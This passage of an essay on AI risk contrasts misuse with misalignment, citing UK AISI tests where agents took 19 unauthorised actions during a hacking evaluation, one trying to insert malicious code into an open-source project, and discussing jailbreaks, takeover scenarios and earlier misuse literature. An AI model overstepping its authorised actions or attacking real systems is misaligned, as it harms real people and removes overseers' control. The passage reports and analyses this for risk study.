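A recent case of the second kind occurred in UK AISI's tests. During an evaluation of hacking ability, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 actions that the testers had not authorised, some of them against real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute knew of no resulting harm. A criminal might ask a model to do something similar, but this agent tried it without a user jailbreaking the model.

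Companies can counter misuse by checking users' identities and closing their accounts, and the police can arrest them, but none of this restrains a model acting on its own aims. Making a model more faithful to its user's wishes reduces the danger of misalignment but increases the danger of misuse, because a perfectly obedient model would help a poisoner. A model that resists jailbreaks has to put its developer's rules above its user's wishes.

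A criminal with a jailbroken chatbot can also usually do less harm than an AI could in the takeovers that Yudkowsky and others described. Criminals have limited time and resources and can usually be stopped after the first attack, whereas nobody would be able to stop the AI after a takeover. Biological weapons are the exception that worries AI companies most, because one person's misuse might start an epidemic that no one could stop.

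Some earlier texts did cover misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper by doing work that had required people, and that it would lead to new kinds of attack. The first prediction closely matches the NCSC's description of autumn 2026, and it would have been wrong if AI had remained too unreliable for criminals to use. The report also discussed offering powerful systems through a central service that can limit what customers do, which is roughly how companies now sell their best models. It did not predict that customers would talk such a system out of its restrictions.

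*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) separated accidents from misuse and added a third category for harm from how AI changes the incentives around it. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) came closer to chatbots, using prompts to make GPT-3 produce extremist text. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that careful prompting could elicit bomb instructions. These texts identified the attacker and the kinds of harm better than most writing about takeovers did, but they explained less about why a model trained to refuse would still comply.
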